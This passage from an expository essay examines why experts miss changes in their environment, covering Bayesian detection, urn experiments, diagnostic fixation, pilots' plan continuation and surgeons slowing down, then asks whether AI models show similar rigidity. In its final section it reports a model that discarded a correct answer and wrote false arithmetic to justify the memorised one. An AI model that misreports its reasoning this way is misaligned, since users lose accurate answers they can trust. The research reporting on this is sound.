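Cosejo, Oesterreich and Ohlsson (2009), in *Re-Categorization*, tested how students cope with an unannounced change of this kind. The students looked at drawings of imaginary Martian bacteria, judged whether each could resist oxygen, and found out at once whether they were right. In two versions of the task, the answer at first depended only on the bulbs on the bacterium's head. Once students had learned this rule, the researchers switched to a different one. Of the 89 students who had learned the first rule, 74 also learned the second, most within 48 attempts.

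The feedback then stopped, and these 74 students judged bacteria they had not seen before. Their answers now fitted the old rule about as often as the new one. Cosejo and colleagues concluded that the old rule still influenced the students, though guessing would have produced the same split. The students had known the old rule for only a few minutes and got immediate feedback on every attempt while learning the new one. Few experts get feedback that good, and they may have used their old rules for decades.

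A change in frequencies is hard to see in any single case because the cues and outcomes are all familiar. It shows up only when someone keeps a tally. In the earlier example, 17 in every 100 children with coughs had a high fever in an ordinary month, compared with 45 in every 100 during an influenza outbreak. A doctor who knew both figures could get good evidence of an outbreak by counting fevers in about 14 coughing children, on average, without waiting for test results.

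### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose a specialist treats 20 patients a year for an uncommon illness, and the usual treatment works for 90% of them. Then the illness changes, and the treatment works for only 80%. How long would it take a perfectly rational specialist to find out?

Each outcome shifts the odds that the success rate has fallen. Failures are twice as common at the new rate (20% instead of 10%), so each failure doubles the odds. Successes are slightly less common (80% instead of 90%), so each success multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. Ten typical patients after the change produce two failures and eight successes, which together multiply the odds by only about 1.56.

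Logarithms make this easier to add up, because multiplying the odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The average evidence from one patient is

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.044

where ln is the natural logarithm and the units are called nats. If the specialist starts with even odds and wants to be sure at odds of 20 to 1, the evidence has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. That takes about 67 patients.

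Most specialists begin the year thinking the odds that their treatment has become less effective are lower than even. If a specialist thinks there is a 1% chance of a change, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the evidence must multiply them by 1,980. That takes about 7.6 nats, or 171 patients.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Patients needed from even odds | Time at 20 patients a year | Patients needed if change seemed 1% likely | Time at 20 patients a year |
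|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67 | 3 years 4 months | 171 | 8 years 7 months |
| 70% | 19 | 1 year | 49 | 2 years 6 months |
| 50% | 6 | 4 months | 15 | 9 months |

Luck makes a large difference to these averages. After 67 patients, only about half of all specialists in this position would have reached odds of 20 to 1. A single year is very weak evidence of whether the success rate has changed. Even at the old rate, the specialist would see four or more failures in about one year in eight. At the new rate, about one year in five would bring two failures or fewer, which would look normal or good.

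The calculation also assumes that the specialist knows exactly what the new success rate would be, remembers every outcome and learns each one immediately, which real experts don't. If the specialist hears about only half the patients, noticing the change takes twice as long. The calculation also assumes that the patients are independent of one another. A bank with 1,000 mortgages has far fewer than 1,000 separate pieces of evidence if all the borrowers depend on the same rising house prices.

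Gradual change is even harder to notice. If the success rate falls from 90% to 89% over a year, a specialist who compares each year only with the one before, and starts from even odds that the rate has dropped, would need about 5,500 patients to detect the change, or more than 270 years of practice. After ten such years, the treatment would work for only 80% of patients, but no year would have looked much worse than the last. Similarly, a fire commander who compared each winter's house fires with the previous winter's could easily have missed the trend towards faster ones.

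### Balls from two urns

People may be faster or slower than this ideal. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) describes businesses that made each mistake. In the 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. In the 1980s Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers moving towards making computer chips with X-rays, expected the whole industry to change and moved resources to match, but the industry did not change. Massey and Wu warn against reading much into such stories, and ran three experiments in which they could calculate the right answer.

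In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw red and blue balls, ten in each round. Each round started with an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch to an urn of mostly blue balls, which it then used for the rest of the round. After each ball, the participants gave the probability that the switch had happened, and more accurate answers earned more money. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw, which was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and how different the urns were. The main colour made up 60% of each urn in the noisiest rounds and 90% in the clearest.

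These two facts should greatly affect how people respond to a blue ball. If *p* is the probability that the switch had already happened and *q* is the chance of a switch before each draw, the odds after a blue ball are

(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)) × *d*

where *d* is how many times likelier a blue ball is from the second urn than from the first. Suppose the first ball is blue, so that *p* was 0. With a 2% chance of a switch and 60:40 urns, *d* is 1.5 and the probability of a switch is only 3%. With a 20% chance and 90:10 urns, *d* is 9 and the probability is 69%.

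The participants adjusted for these differences, but not enough. In the clearest rounds with the most frequent switches, a typical blue ball should have raised their estimates by about 23 percentage points, but it raised them by about 12. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations, and most strongly in this one. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the latest signal and too little to the system that produced it.

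System neglect predicts where people will react too much or too little compared with other situations, but not whether they will be too slow overall. In the third experiment, 50 students had to predict the colour of each ball, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, so this time they overreacted overall. They first predicted blue when the chance that the switch had happened was only 11% on average with noisy urns and rare switches, but waited until it was 90% with clear urns and frequent switches.

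A second experiment dealt with the objection that people who make random errors can only underestimate a probability close to 100%. Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls for which the right answer was always near 50%, and 32 students showed the same pattern.

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 30 people in a brain scanner. These participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. They multiplied the odds by about 2 when a blue ball should have multiplied them by 1.5, and by only 3.5 when it should have multiplied them by 9. Another 30 people made similar errors about the reliability of the balls when no switch was possible. The economics paper *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*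 (2021) found the same pattern.

The scans linked the two kinds of neglect to different parts of the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead, was related to how much people adjusted to the chance of a switch, and it also tracked their belief that a switch had happened. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal areas was related to how much they adjusted to the reliability of the balls. These are correlations, so they don't show that the brain activity causes the errors. People who adjusted well to the chance of a switch were not reliably better at adjusting to the reliability of the balls, though 30 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

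Many experts get noisy feedback in settings that rarely change. If these results carry over to work, system neglect predicts that such experts will be relatively prone to false alarms, so it is surprising when they miss a change. They probably aren't just slow to respond to evidence in general. The difference may be that the students knew a switch might happen, were watching for it, and couldn't mistake a blue ball for a red one. At work, an expert may not be considering that the environment might change, and has to interpret each sign before it can count as evidence.

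### Explaining away the signs

In Klein's collection of poor decisions, some people had misread a situation and then explained away each sign of their mistake. Each explanation may be sensible on its own. A doctor treating a patient with breathing trouble might think asthma is nine times as likely as a blocked breathing tube. If a sign then appears that is twice as likely with a blocked tube as with asthma, the odds of asthma fall to 9 to 2, and the doctor is right to go on suspecting it. After four independent signs of this strength, the odds are 9 to 16, and a blocked tube is the better explanation. But a doctor who dismisses each sign because asthma is still more likely, and then forgets the sign, will be as confident of asthma at the fourth sign as at the first.

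Jenny Rudolph, who studies how doctors handle crises, watched 39 trainee anaesthetists face almost this problem in a realistic simulated operating theatre. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the results. Each doctor took over care of a woman who urgently needed her appendix removed, and soon found that her oxygen level was falling. Mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Asthma, a collapsed lung and several other problems were also plausible, but there was evidence against each of them. Nine of the 39 doctors identified the blockage, and seven fixed it.

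Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups by how they had tackled the problem.

| Approach | Doctors | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps tried for a diagnosis | Fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

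The fixated doctors had thought of other diagnoses, nearly four each on average, but kept returning to the first. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, report that these doctors came to interpret the patient's responses as support for it. Many kept repeating one treatment, which produced little new information. In the researchers' computer model of how this could happen, the doctor gives less weight to new cues as a diagnosis comes to seem more plausible. Contrary cues then weaken the diagnosis less, so it seems more plausible still.

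Seventeen doctors, more than the number who fixated, had plenty of ideas but dropped each one before testing it properly, so they never found out which were wrong. The adaptive doctors considered fewer diagnoses than this group but followed the standard steps further, and those steps produced the cues that ruled diagnoses out. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design, because Rudolph defined the groups by the doctors' behaviour, but that doesn't explain why only seven of the 39 fixed the problem. Rudolph's dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, attributes the failures to limits in reflection and communication rather than to weak technical knowledge.

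All 39 were trainees, but experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* used emergencies simulated on a computer screen, and 63% of participants became fixated or failed to revise a plan when the cues no longer fitted it. Even anaesthetists with years of experience made serious errors.

### Does a wrong first idea cause the error?

A doctor who settles on asthma and misses a blocked tube might have missed it even without thinking of asthma, so observing the mistake can't show that the first idea caused it. Researchers can test whether it did by giving some doctors a misleading idea at the start and letting others form their own.

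In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues used a simulated patient who was having a heart attack. In one version, the patient said his family doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. In another, he said only that the doctor had called it an emergency.

| Participants | Correct with no suggested diagnosis | Correct after the wrong suggestion |
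|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 48 of 52 (92%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Physicians | 20 of 21 (95%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Physicians who heard the wrong suggestion were more likely to examine the patient's legs, where such clots often form, and less likely to give a heart drug. Students who realized the suggestion was wrong had more often asked what the chest pain felt like and whether it spread. But students who had listed these as typical signs of a heart attack in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely than others to ask about them. They knew the signs but didn't think of them when they were considering a clot.

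The physicians resisted the suggestion better than the students did. All but two of the 23 physicians either made the right diagnosis or ordered the heart tracing that would probably have revealed it. The researchers stopped the physicians' trial early because the effect was already clear, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects.

*The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025) reports a similar test, in which 34 anaesthetic doctors had to diagnose a blocked breathing tube in a simulation. Half read that the patient had poorly controlled asthma, and the other half that the patient had been healthy. Both groups took a median of 240 seconds to diagnose the blockage, but the simulation ended after 240 seconds of falling oxygen, so this measure could show little difference between them. Nine of the 17 doctors who read about asthma considered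 the right diagnosis, compared with 12 of the other 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The examiners saw doctors in both groups fixate on a single diagnosis. Only 13 of the 34 removed the tube, which would have saved the patient. So a misleading handover may make fixation worse, but doctors can also fixate without one.

### Pilots who keep to the plan

For pilots, the situation may also change after they have read it correctly. A crew might reasonably decide to land when a storm is still some distance from the airport, but the storm may arrive before the plane does. Continuing with the original plan despite signs that conditions have changed is called a plan continuation error.

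The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents that crews had helped to cause and found that poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them (Orasanu and Martin, 1998, *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*). Judith Orasanu and her colleagues later classed about three quarters of those decisions as plan continuation errors, most of them made during the approach or landing. The Flight Safety Foundation lists both plan continuation and "snowballing workload", in which one task keeps creating more work, among the most common themes in a study of 19 airline accidents. A busy crew has little time to ask whether the plan still makes sense, and changing it would add to the work.

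These figures come only from accidents, so they leave out the crews who carried on in similar weather and landed safely. Hindsight may also have made the warning signs look clearer to investigators than they did to the crews.

It is unclear how many of these pilots failed to notice the change. Some may have thought the weather was better than it was. Others may have seen it getting worse and accepted the risk, perhaps because they had already come so far. Both groups would appear in the accident records as having continued with the plan, although only the first failed to notice the change.

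### When is it a mistake to be slow?

An expert who takes years to notice a change may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the specialist whose success rate fell to 80% has a typical first year, with four failures in 20 patients. If a change seemed 1% likely at the start of the year, it should seem about 2.4% likely at the end, so the specialist still has good reason to think that the treatment hasn't become worse, even though it has.

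If the success rate had fallen to 50% instead, a typical year would bring ten failures. Even a specialist who had thought such a change only 1% likely should then put the odds in its favour at more than 200 to 1, and it would be a mistake to blame bad luck. The fixated trainees also made a mistake, because there was evidence against their diagnosis and they could have found more within minutes.

Waiting until a change is likely can also be a mistake. Suppose that continuing to a stormy airport would do 100 times as much harm, if the danger is real, as an unnecessary diversion would. The crew should then divert once the chance of real danger is above about 1%, even if they correctly believe that the landing would probably be safe.

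It may be reasonable for one specialist to miss a change but unreasonable for a whole profession to miss it. Fifty specialists who each treat 20 patients a year see 1,000 between them. If they pooled their results, they would typically have enough evidence of a fall from 90% to 80% in about two months, even if they had initially thought such a fall only 1% likely. A specialist working alone would need more than eight years.

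## What makes experts stop and think again?

An expert who can detect a change only by counting outcomes may need years to notice it. Other changes become apparent within a single case, because something the expert expected doesn't happen.

*4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR* (Clark, 2010) quotes researchers' description of a surgeon who stopped to think during an operation. He was supervising a trainee who was cutting through a patient's liver when he noticed that the anatomy was unusual. He said "What the hell is that?" and put his hand in the way so that the trainee couldn't continue. Then he closed his eyes and turned his face upwards for a few seconds. He half-joked to the researcher watching that he was consulting a textbook on the ceiling.

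In the recognition-primed decision model, an expert who recognises a situation also has expectations about it. The surgeon presumably had expectations about what the trainee would find next. When the liver didn't match them, he stopped the operation before he had worked out what he was seeing, then searched his memory for a better interpretation.

Such a warning is stronger when the expectancy was more definite. If a sign appears in 95% of cases that the expert has read correctly and 30% of those the expert has misread, its absence multiplies the odds of a misreading by 14 (70% ÷ 5%). If it appears in 60% of correctly read cases and 50% of misread ones, its absence multiplies the odds by only 1.25. If it is equally common in both, its absence is no warning. This was the fruit buyer's situation, because the new peaches were as red as the old ones.

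### Surgeons who slow down

The liver operation was one of 29 observed for *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), a study of how surgeons move from routine, largely automatic operating to more effortful work. Carol-anne Moulton of the University of Toronto and her colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons at four hospitals and spent 147 hours watching five specialists in liver, pancreas and bile duct surgery. They called the shift to effortful work "slowing down", but it is a change in attention, and the surgeon's hands may keep moving at the same pace.

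The most extreme response was to stop the operation. Other surgeons asked for quiet or had the music turned off. Some let the noise continue but dropped out of the conversation. In the mildest response, which the researchers called fine-tuning, a surgeon dealt with a small problem while continuing to operate and often to talk. During one operation, with U2 playing, the surgeon noticed some bleeding, fell silent and concentrated on what the team had just cut. The trainee who had made the cut kept talking, and two other junior people were nodding their heads to the music.

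In *‘Slowing Down When You Should’*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) used the interviews to work out what prompted the shift. Surgeons planned some of these moments before the operation. They might know that a step is always risky, such as tying off the vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, or have seen something abnormal on the patient's scan. Other moments were responses to something unexpected, such as a tumour stuck to the tissue around it. The surgeons said that tiredness and confidence also affected whether they slowed down.

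Surgeons sometimes failed to slow down when they should have. Moulton and colleagues called this drifting and found that it led to errors and near misses. One surgeon had carefully exposed an artery that was in an unusual place. About half an hour later, while chatting with the trainee during a routine step, he forgot about the artery and tied it off along with the bile duct. He had already noticed the anomaly, so the error was a lapse of attention rather than a lack of knowledge. Another surgeon said that bile duct injuries always seem to happen in easy gallbladder operations, because people relax and talk. According to Clark, the researchers concluded that drifting surgeons stop doing the monitoring that would show them when to slow down.

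These studies describe the shift well, but they don't show how often surgeons fail to make it. The researchers note that an error is often the only evidence of drifting, so they would have missed any surgeon who drifted without doing harm. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) points out that the researchers also chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgment. Less respected surgeons may behave differently. Many of the surgeons interviewed denied ever operating on autopilot.

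A later Moulton Lab project compared how ten surgeons reacted to the same events. The surgeons, who had each done more than 250 gallbladder removals, thought aloud while watching edited videos of that operation. The researchers had hoped to find moments that concerned all of them and use those to teach trainees. The surgeons agreed on some moments but varied considerably overall. Either some of them missed real warnings or others worried about nothing, and we can't tell which from how many agreed.

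### A quick test for thinking longer

An expert who stopped to question every reading of a situation would get little done. Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, developed the recognition/metacognition model to explain how people use their experience while coping with uncertainty and novelty. In this model, experienced people form a first reading by recognition, then quickly check whether delay is acceptable, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or problematic in some way. If all three are true, they examine the reading more closely. Otherwise they act on it.

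In the closer examination, experts look for gaps in the evidence, conflicts within it and doubtful assumptions. For example, a doctor who suspects asthma might notice that the asthma drug hasn't worked. The doctor can resolve this conflict by assuming that the drug needs more time. But each new conflict needs another assumption, and a diagnosis that depends on four of them should look less plausible than it did at the start. Considering the assumptions together counters the habit of explaining away one sign at a time.

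A simple calculation shows the logic of the quick test. Let *p* be the probability that the first reading is wrong, *s* the chance that further thought would reveal the mistake in time, *L* the harm the mistake would do and *c* the cost of the delay. If thinking does no other harm, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a mistake would do 100 units of harm, further thought would catch half of all mistakes, and the delay would do two units of harm. Further thought is then worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the expert is mistaken, is above 4%. An expert who puts *p* at 1% in a routine case should carry on, and one who puts it at 20% after seeing something odd should stop and think.

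The expert can often judge *L* and *c* from plain facts, such as what happens if a surgeon cuts an artery. But the expert estimates *p* largely from how familiar the situation seems, which itself comes from recognition. If the environment changes but cases still look the same, *p* might be 60% while the expert still puts it at 1%. Further thought would then prevent 30 units of harm on average, compared with a *c* of two units, but the expert expects it to prevent only half a unit and doesn't stop to think.

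Klein has argued that experience can make this worse. Commoncog's *Business Expertise* quotes his theory that as people's understanding of their work becomes more sophisticated, they "grow more effective in explaining away inconsistencies". The theory is plausible, but in the experiment with the simulated heart attack, the physicians resisted the misleading diagnosis better than the students did. Experience can therefore help people notice a wrong reading of a situation as well as excuse it.

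The expert could try to judge whether the sense of familiarity is reliable in this case, but that judgment would also rest on experience from before the change. So would any further judgment made to check it.

A second person can help if the two people don't miss all the same situations. Suppose each of two surgeons misses 30% of the situations that call for a pause. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of those situations will be missed by both (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If they learned from the same cases and rely on the same cues, they may miss the same situations, and the second surgeon adds nothing. The Moulton Lab's videos are mildly encouraging, because surgeons who worry at different moments probably don't miss all the same things. Two surgeons will also raise more false alarms than one.

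### Practice that prepares people for change

Changing how experts are trained can improve their sense of what is unfamiliar. In a 1986 essay, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts are fast and accurate in familiar conditions, while adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can alter them or invent new ones. A cook who knows what eggs do in a cake is more likely to replace them successfully than one who has only followed the recipe. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive if their working conditions varied, if they could experiment without much at stake, and if those around them valued understanding as well as quick results.

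The essay proposed a distinction but did not test a training method. Calling people adaptive after they have coped with a change also does not explain how they coped. The grandmasters who saw why the knight's new position mattered fit the description, but nobody had trained them to be adaptive.

Varied practice can also make experts less accurate before conditions change. A fruit buyer who had learned from many varieties, including some that turn red before they ripen, would have put less weight on redness from the start. Like the earlier buyer who weighted redness and scent equally, this buyer would have been slightly less accurate before the change but would have kept more of that accuracy afterwards. In this example, variety protects accuracy only if the practice included the kind of change that later occurs.

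The Boeing 747 pilots struggled with unfamiliar versions of emergencies they had practised, which is a reason to vary drills, but that study didn't test varied training. Annemarie Landman and her colleagues tested it in a flight simulator in 2018. Pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a later surprise than pilots whose practice had been predictable. This is some of the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, though the experiment was small and tested pilots soon after training. A surprise in a simulator is also easier to notice than a gradual change at work, because the aircraft behaves strangely at once.

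Some training makes people watch their old methods fail. In the 1990s the researcher Lia DiBello ran workshops for staff at a plant that was introducing a new computer system to plan production. According to Commoncog, teams ran a pretend factory that made origami starships, and had to keep stocks low and profits high. In the first round they could organise the work however they liked, and they all fell back on what they did in their real jobs. Mechanics delivered on time but overspent on ready-made parts. Analysts and supervisors were so reluctant to spend that they often ordered materials too late. By the end of the first morning, most teams were bankrupt, unable to deliver or arguing so fiercely that the organisers stopped the game.

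Workshop participants kept to their habits even though the organisers had told them to work differently and they knew how the game was scored. They noticed the assumptions behind their decisions only when they reviewed their results. They then built a version of the new system by hand and played again, with very different results. The organisers had taught them a better method in the meantime, so the earlier failure only partly explains the change. But the workshop suggests that a clear record of the poor results of old habits is more effective than an instruction to change.

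### Checks that don't wait for doubt

Other remedies don't require the expert to feel that anything is wrong. Some surgeons, for example, always slow down before a risky step. In the calculation above, if a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, a check is worthwhile even when the expert thinks the chance of error is only 1%. For the most dangerous steps, always pausing can therefore be better than pausing only when a case seems unusual.

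Klein's premortem is a similar check for plans. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each writes down reasons why. This gives people who had kept quiet about their doubts a reason to raise them. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons.

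Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it does not necessarily lead to a better decision, and a premortem could also cause a team to drop a good plan. A premortem is also limited because people can check only for the problems they think of, as was true of the lieutenant in the highway rescue. In 2005, a team of bankers who had never seen house prices fall across the country might have listed many reasons a plan could fail and left that one out.

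An expert who tallies outcomes can detect a change without suspecting one or knowing what changed. If the fruit buyer wrote down a prediction for each of 14 peaches and then measured their sugar, the buyer would have about an 80% chance of finding that accuracy had dropped from 0.85 by more than luck could easily explain. Tallies work much less well when outcomes are slow to appear or partly hidden, and an expert who sees few cases needs to pool results with colleagues.

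The best field evidence for outside checks comes from the Swedish cardiologists, who responded quickly to warnings about a problem they could hardly have found in their own cases. Some of those warnings did not hold up, so an outside check can be mistaken too. It still helps because its mistakes come from a different source than the expert's.

Outside reviewers need some independence for the same reason. A reviewer who knows less about the work but asks what has changed since the expert learned it may be more useful than a second expert with the same training.

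### Managers who switched between habit and deliberation

All of these checks assume that experts will make better decisions if they think again. Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2018), in *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, found some support for this, but only for some problems. In their laboratory study, the experienced managers and entrepreneurs who did best tended to rely on quick, semi-automatic thinking when a problem was well structured and to deliberate more when it wasn't. Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni call this ability to match one's thinking to the problem cognitive flexibility.

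*Microfoundations of Problem Solving*, a later paper that analysed the same recordings of managers thinking aloud, describes one of the badly structured problems. The 49 participants had to imagine leading a small indigenous tribe with few resources and keeping it safe from outside invaders. They weren't told how long they had, how others would react or exactly what safety meant, and they got no feedback on their ideas. None had led a tribe, so they had no relevant habits to rely on, and it isn't surprising that deliberation was associated with better answers.

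The finding is a correlation, so more capable managers may have been better at both kinds of problem. The researchers also chose the problems and presented them one at a time, whereas at work a manager first has to realise that a familiar-looking problem has changed. Nowinska and Pedersen (2024) note that management researchers have largely ignored how people switch between intuition and analysis.

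"Thinking more" can also mean different things. In the recordings, some managers concentrated on understanding the problem and others on carrying out a solution. Follow-up experiments in *Microfoundations of Problem Solving* directed people's attention to one or the other. People who focused on understanding the problem spent more effort reorganising its elements, while those who focused on carrying out a solution thought more about its possible consequences. An expert who has misread a situation needs the first kind of thought, because the second may only produce a more careful plan for the wrong problem.

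### When more thinking made decisions worse

In *When Reflection Hurts*, Alves, Vastola and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sudden change. They had 160 MBA students with management experience play a card game in pairs. Each round had 40 deals of six cards, with two face up on the table, two face down and one held by each player. Players took turns swapping their card for one on the table, or passing, until a particular red two reached a target position. They couldn't talk, and each had different restrictions on swaps at the target. They earned more if they used fewer moves.

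After the first round, the researchers announced that the two of clubs was now the target card and that the players had exchanged roles, so the old sequences of moves no longer worked. Just before the announcement, each player had written a short account of a past experience. Half wrote about a time when intuition had served them well or careful reflection badly, which was meant to make them rely on intuition. The other half wrote about the reverse. Half the pairs in each group could also see, as they played, how far they were from the best solution. The table shows average earnings per pair in the second round.

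| Information during play | Encouraged to use intuition | Encouraged to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Could see distance from the best solution | $28.60 | $27.96 |
| Could not see it | $28.11 | $25.68 |

The two groups had earned almost the same in the first round, and their performance fell by about the same amount when the rules changed. The intuition group then improved faster. They wasted 1.9 moves per deal, compared with 2.7 for the reflection group, and finished the round in 18 minutes instead of 23. They also settled on a smaller set of move patterns and repeated them more often, while the reflection group kept trying alternatives. Repeating the same patterns may have helped because partners who can't talk have to predict each other's moves.

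The study by Alves and colleagues doesn't quite justify its title, because without a group that wrote about something neutral, the results can't show whether reflection hurt or intuition helped. It is also unclear what the writing task did. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared many such techniques in an experiment with 3,667 people and found that asking people to recall experiences with intuition or reason failed to change how they thought in the intended way. Alves and colleagues report that their own checks showed the task had worked. But among pairs without the extra information, the gap between the groups was about two and a half standard deviations, which is remarkably large for roughly a hundred words of writing. Another 77 people dropped out because of unexpected workload, although the researchers found no sign that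 this had biased the results.

Even if the result holds, it comes from people who had just heard that the rules were different. The study did not test whether the reflection group would have noticed an unannounced change sooner.

The two studies can both be right, because different approaches suited their problems. The managers in the tribe problem had one attempt and no feedback, so careful thought was the only way to improve an answer. The card players had 40 attempts, and they could learn something about the new game from each move, which cost only ten cents. Those who reflected did clearly worse only when they couldn't see how far they were from the best solution, and so had less to reason from. The handball players' later ideas tended to be worse than their first. More thinking seems most likely to harm a decision when the first idea comes from real skill, or when people would learn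 more by trying something quickly than by analyzing it. A surgeon who sees unfamiliar anatomy can't safely experiment on it, and so has good reason to stop and think.

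## Do trained AI systems fail in the same way?

Kahneman and Klein thought an organisation should replace human judgment with an algorithm only if changing conditions were unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. Even then, they wanted people to supervise it and catch relevant changes in the environment. But they warned that people who supervise an automatic system tend to become passive and less alert.

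A formula that replaced the fruit buyer would need this kind of supervision. If it used the buyer's own weights, it would be slightly more accurate than the buyer, at 0.89 compared with 0.85, because it would apply them with perfect consistency. After the growers switched varieties, the formula's accuracy would fall to 0.40 and the buyer's to 0.38. The formula would lose about as much accuracy as the buyer, and no one could tell from its scores that redness had stopped being informative.

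Modern AI systems learn complicated rules, called policies, that map what they observe to what they do. A self-driving car's policy turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into the next words. Training makes responses that scored well more likely. Like an expert's intuition, a policy is shaped by past feedback and may respond just as fluently where that feedback no longer applies. Engineers call such situations "out of distribution" because they differ from those the system was trained on.

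A wrong answer doesn't prove that old learning got in the way, since the system may lack the knowledge, as a novice does. A better test is a problem that closely resembles a familiar one but needs a different answer. If the system gives the familiar answer, but can solve similar problems when no familiar answer is available, old learning probably caused the error. Researchers found this kind of evidence in chess players by moving one bishop so that the familiar solution no longer worked.

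### Familiar problems with a changed detail

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) describes medical questions that test for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one. The questions were designed to make a standard medical pattern tempting where it didn't fit. Language models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o1, did worse than physicians and were more confident than their accuracy justified. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so that ability alone did not prevent the errors.

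But the researchers chose traps meant for language models, not for doctors. Their results show that the models could be inflexible, but not that they were less flexible than physicians across medicine. Developers have also replaced these models several times since, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday.

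Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each, three of each kind. They accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles with no trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
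| People: looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models and the people had almost the same overall accuracy, 68% and 66%. People often missed a trick that was there, while models often gave answers that relied on a trick when there was none. Such answers made up about 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

To see whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the stored answer interfered with solving the altered riddle.

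The study by Fascendini and colleagues is weak evidence that models are more rigid than people. It excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no stored answer to interfere. A fairer comparison would use people who knew all 30 riddles by heart. They might make some of the same mistakes as the models, given that baseball fans got stuck on "home plate".

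People and models were also tested under different conditions. People saw both kinds of question in one sitting and had as long as they liked, so they could learn that some questions were straightforward. Models saw each question on its own, had to explain the answer in one sentence and did not use extended reasoning. A question that looks like a riddle usually is one, so expecting a trick is a reasonable first guess. The researchers reply that the models still failed to check whether there was one. This is fair, because the word "Monday" was in plain view, whereas the fruit buyer couldn't see any difference in the peaches.

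One of the nine models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had largely overcome the problem. It was right 91% of the time overall, so even if it solved every genuine riddle, it must have solved about 82% of the altered ones, which is at least as good as the people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model, had one of the largest drops in accuracy from genuine to altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 did too, though it is much closer in age to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models had not all improved in the same way. Better models than these nine are now available, and the study can't show how they would do, particularly with time to reason.

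*ReverseMath* (2026) reports similar errors on mathematics problems that were rewritten so that the solver has to find a different quantity. Models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. In one case, a model correctly worked out that the new answer was −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and replaced −1 with 20, the original answer. To get 20, it wrote 100 − |−1| = 20, although the left side equals 99.

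The model produced the right answer and then produced reasons to reject it, much as some of Klein's decision makers explained away signs that they were wrong. More reasoning made this answer worse. The error seems rarer on newer sets of problems, such as those from a 2025 mathematics competition, than on older ones that are more likely to have been in the training data. This is consistent with memorised answers causing the error, though the newer problems may differ in other ways too.

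### A familiar name and a missing "I don't know"

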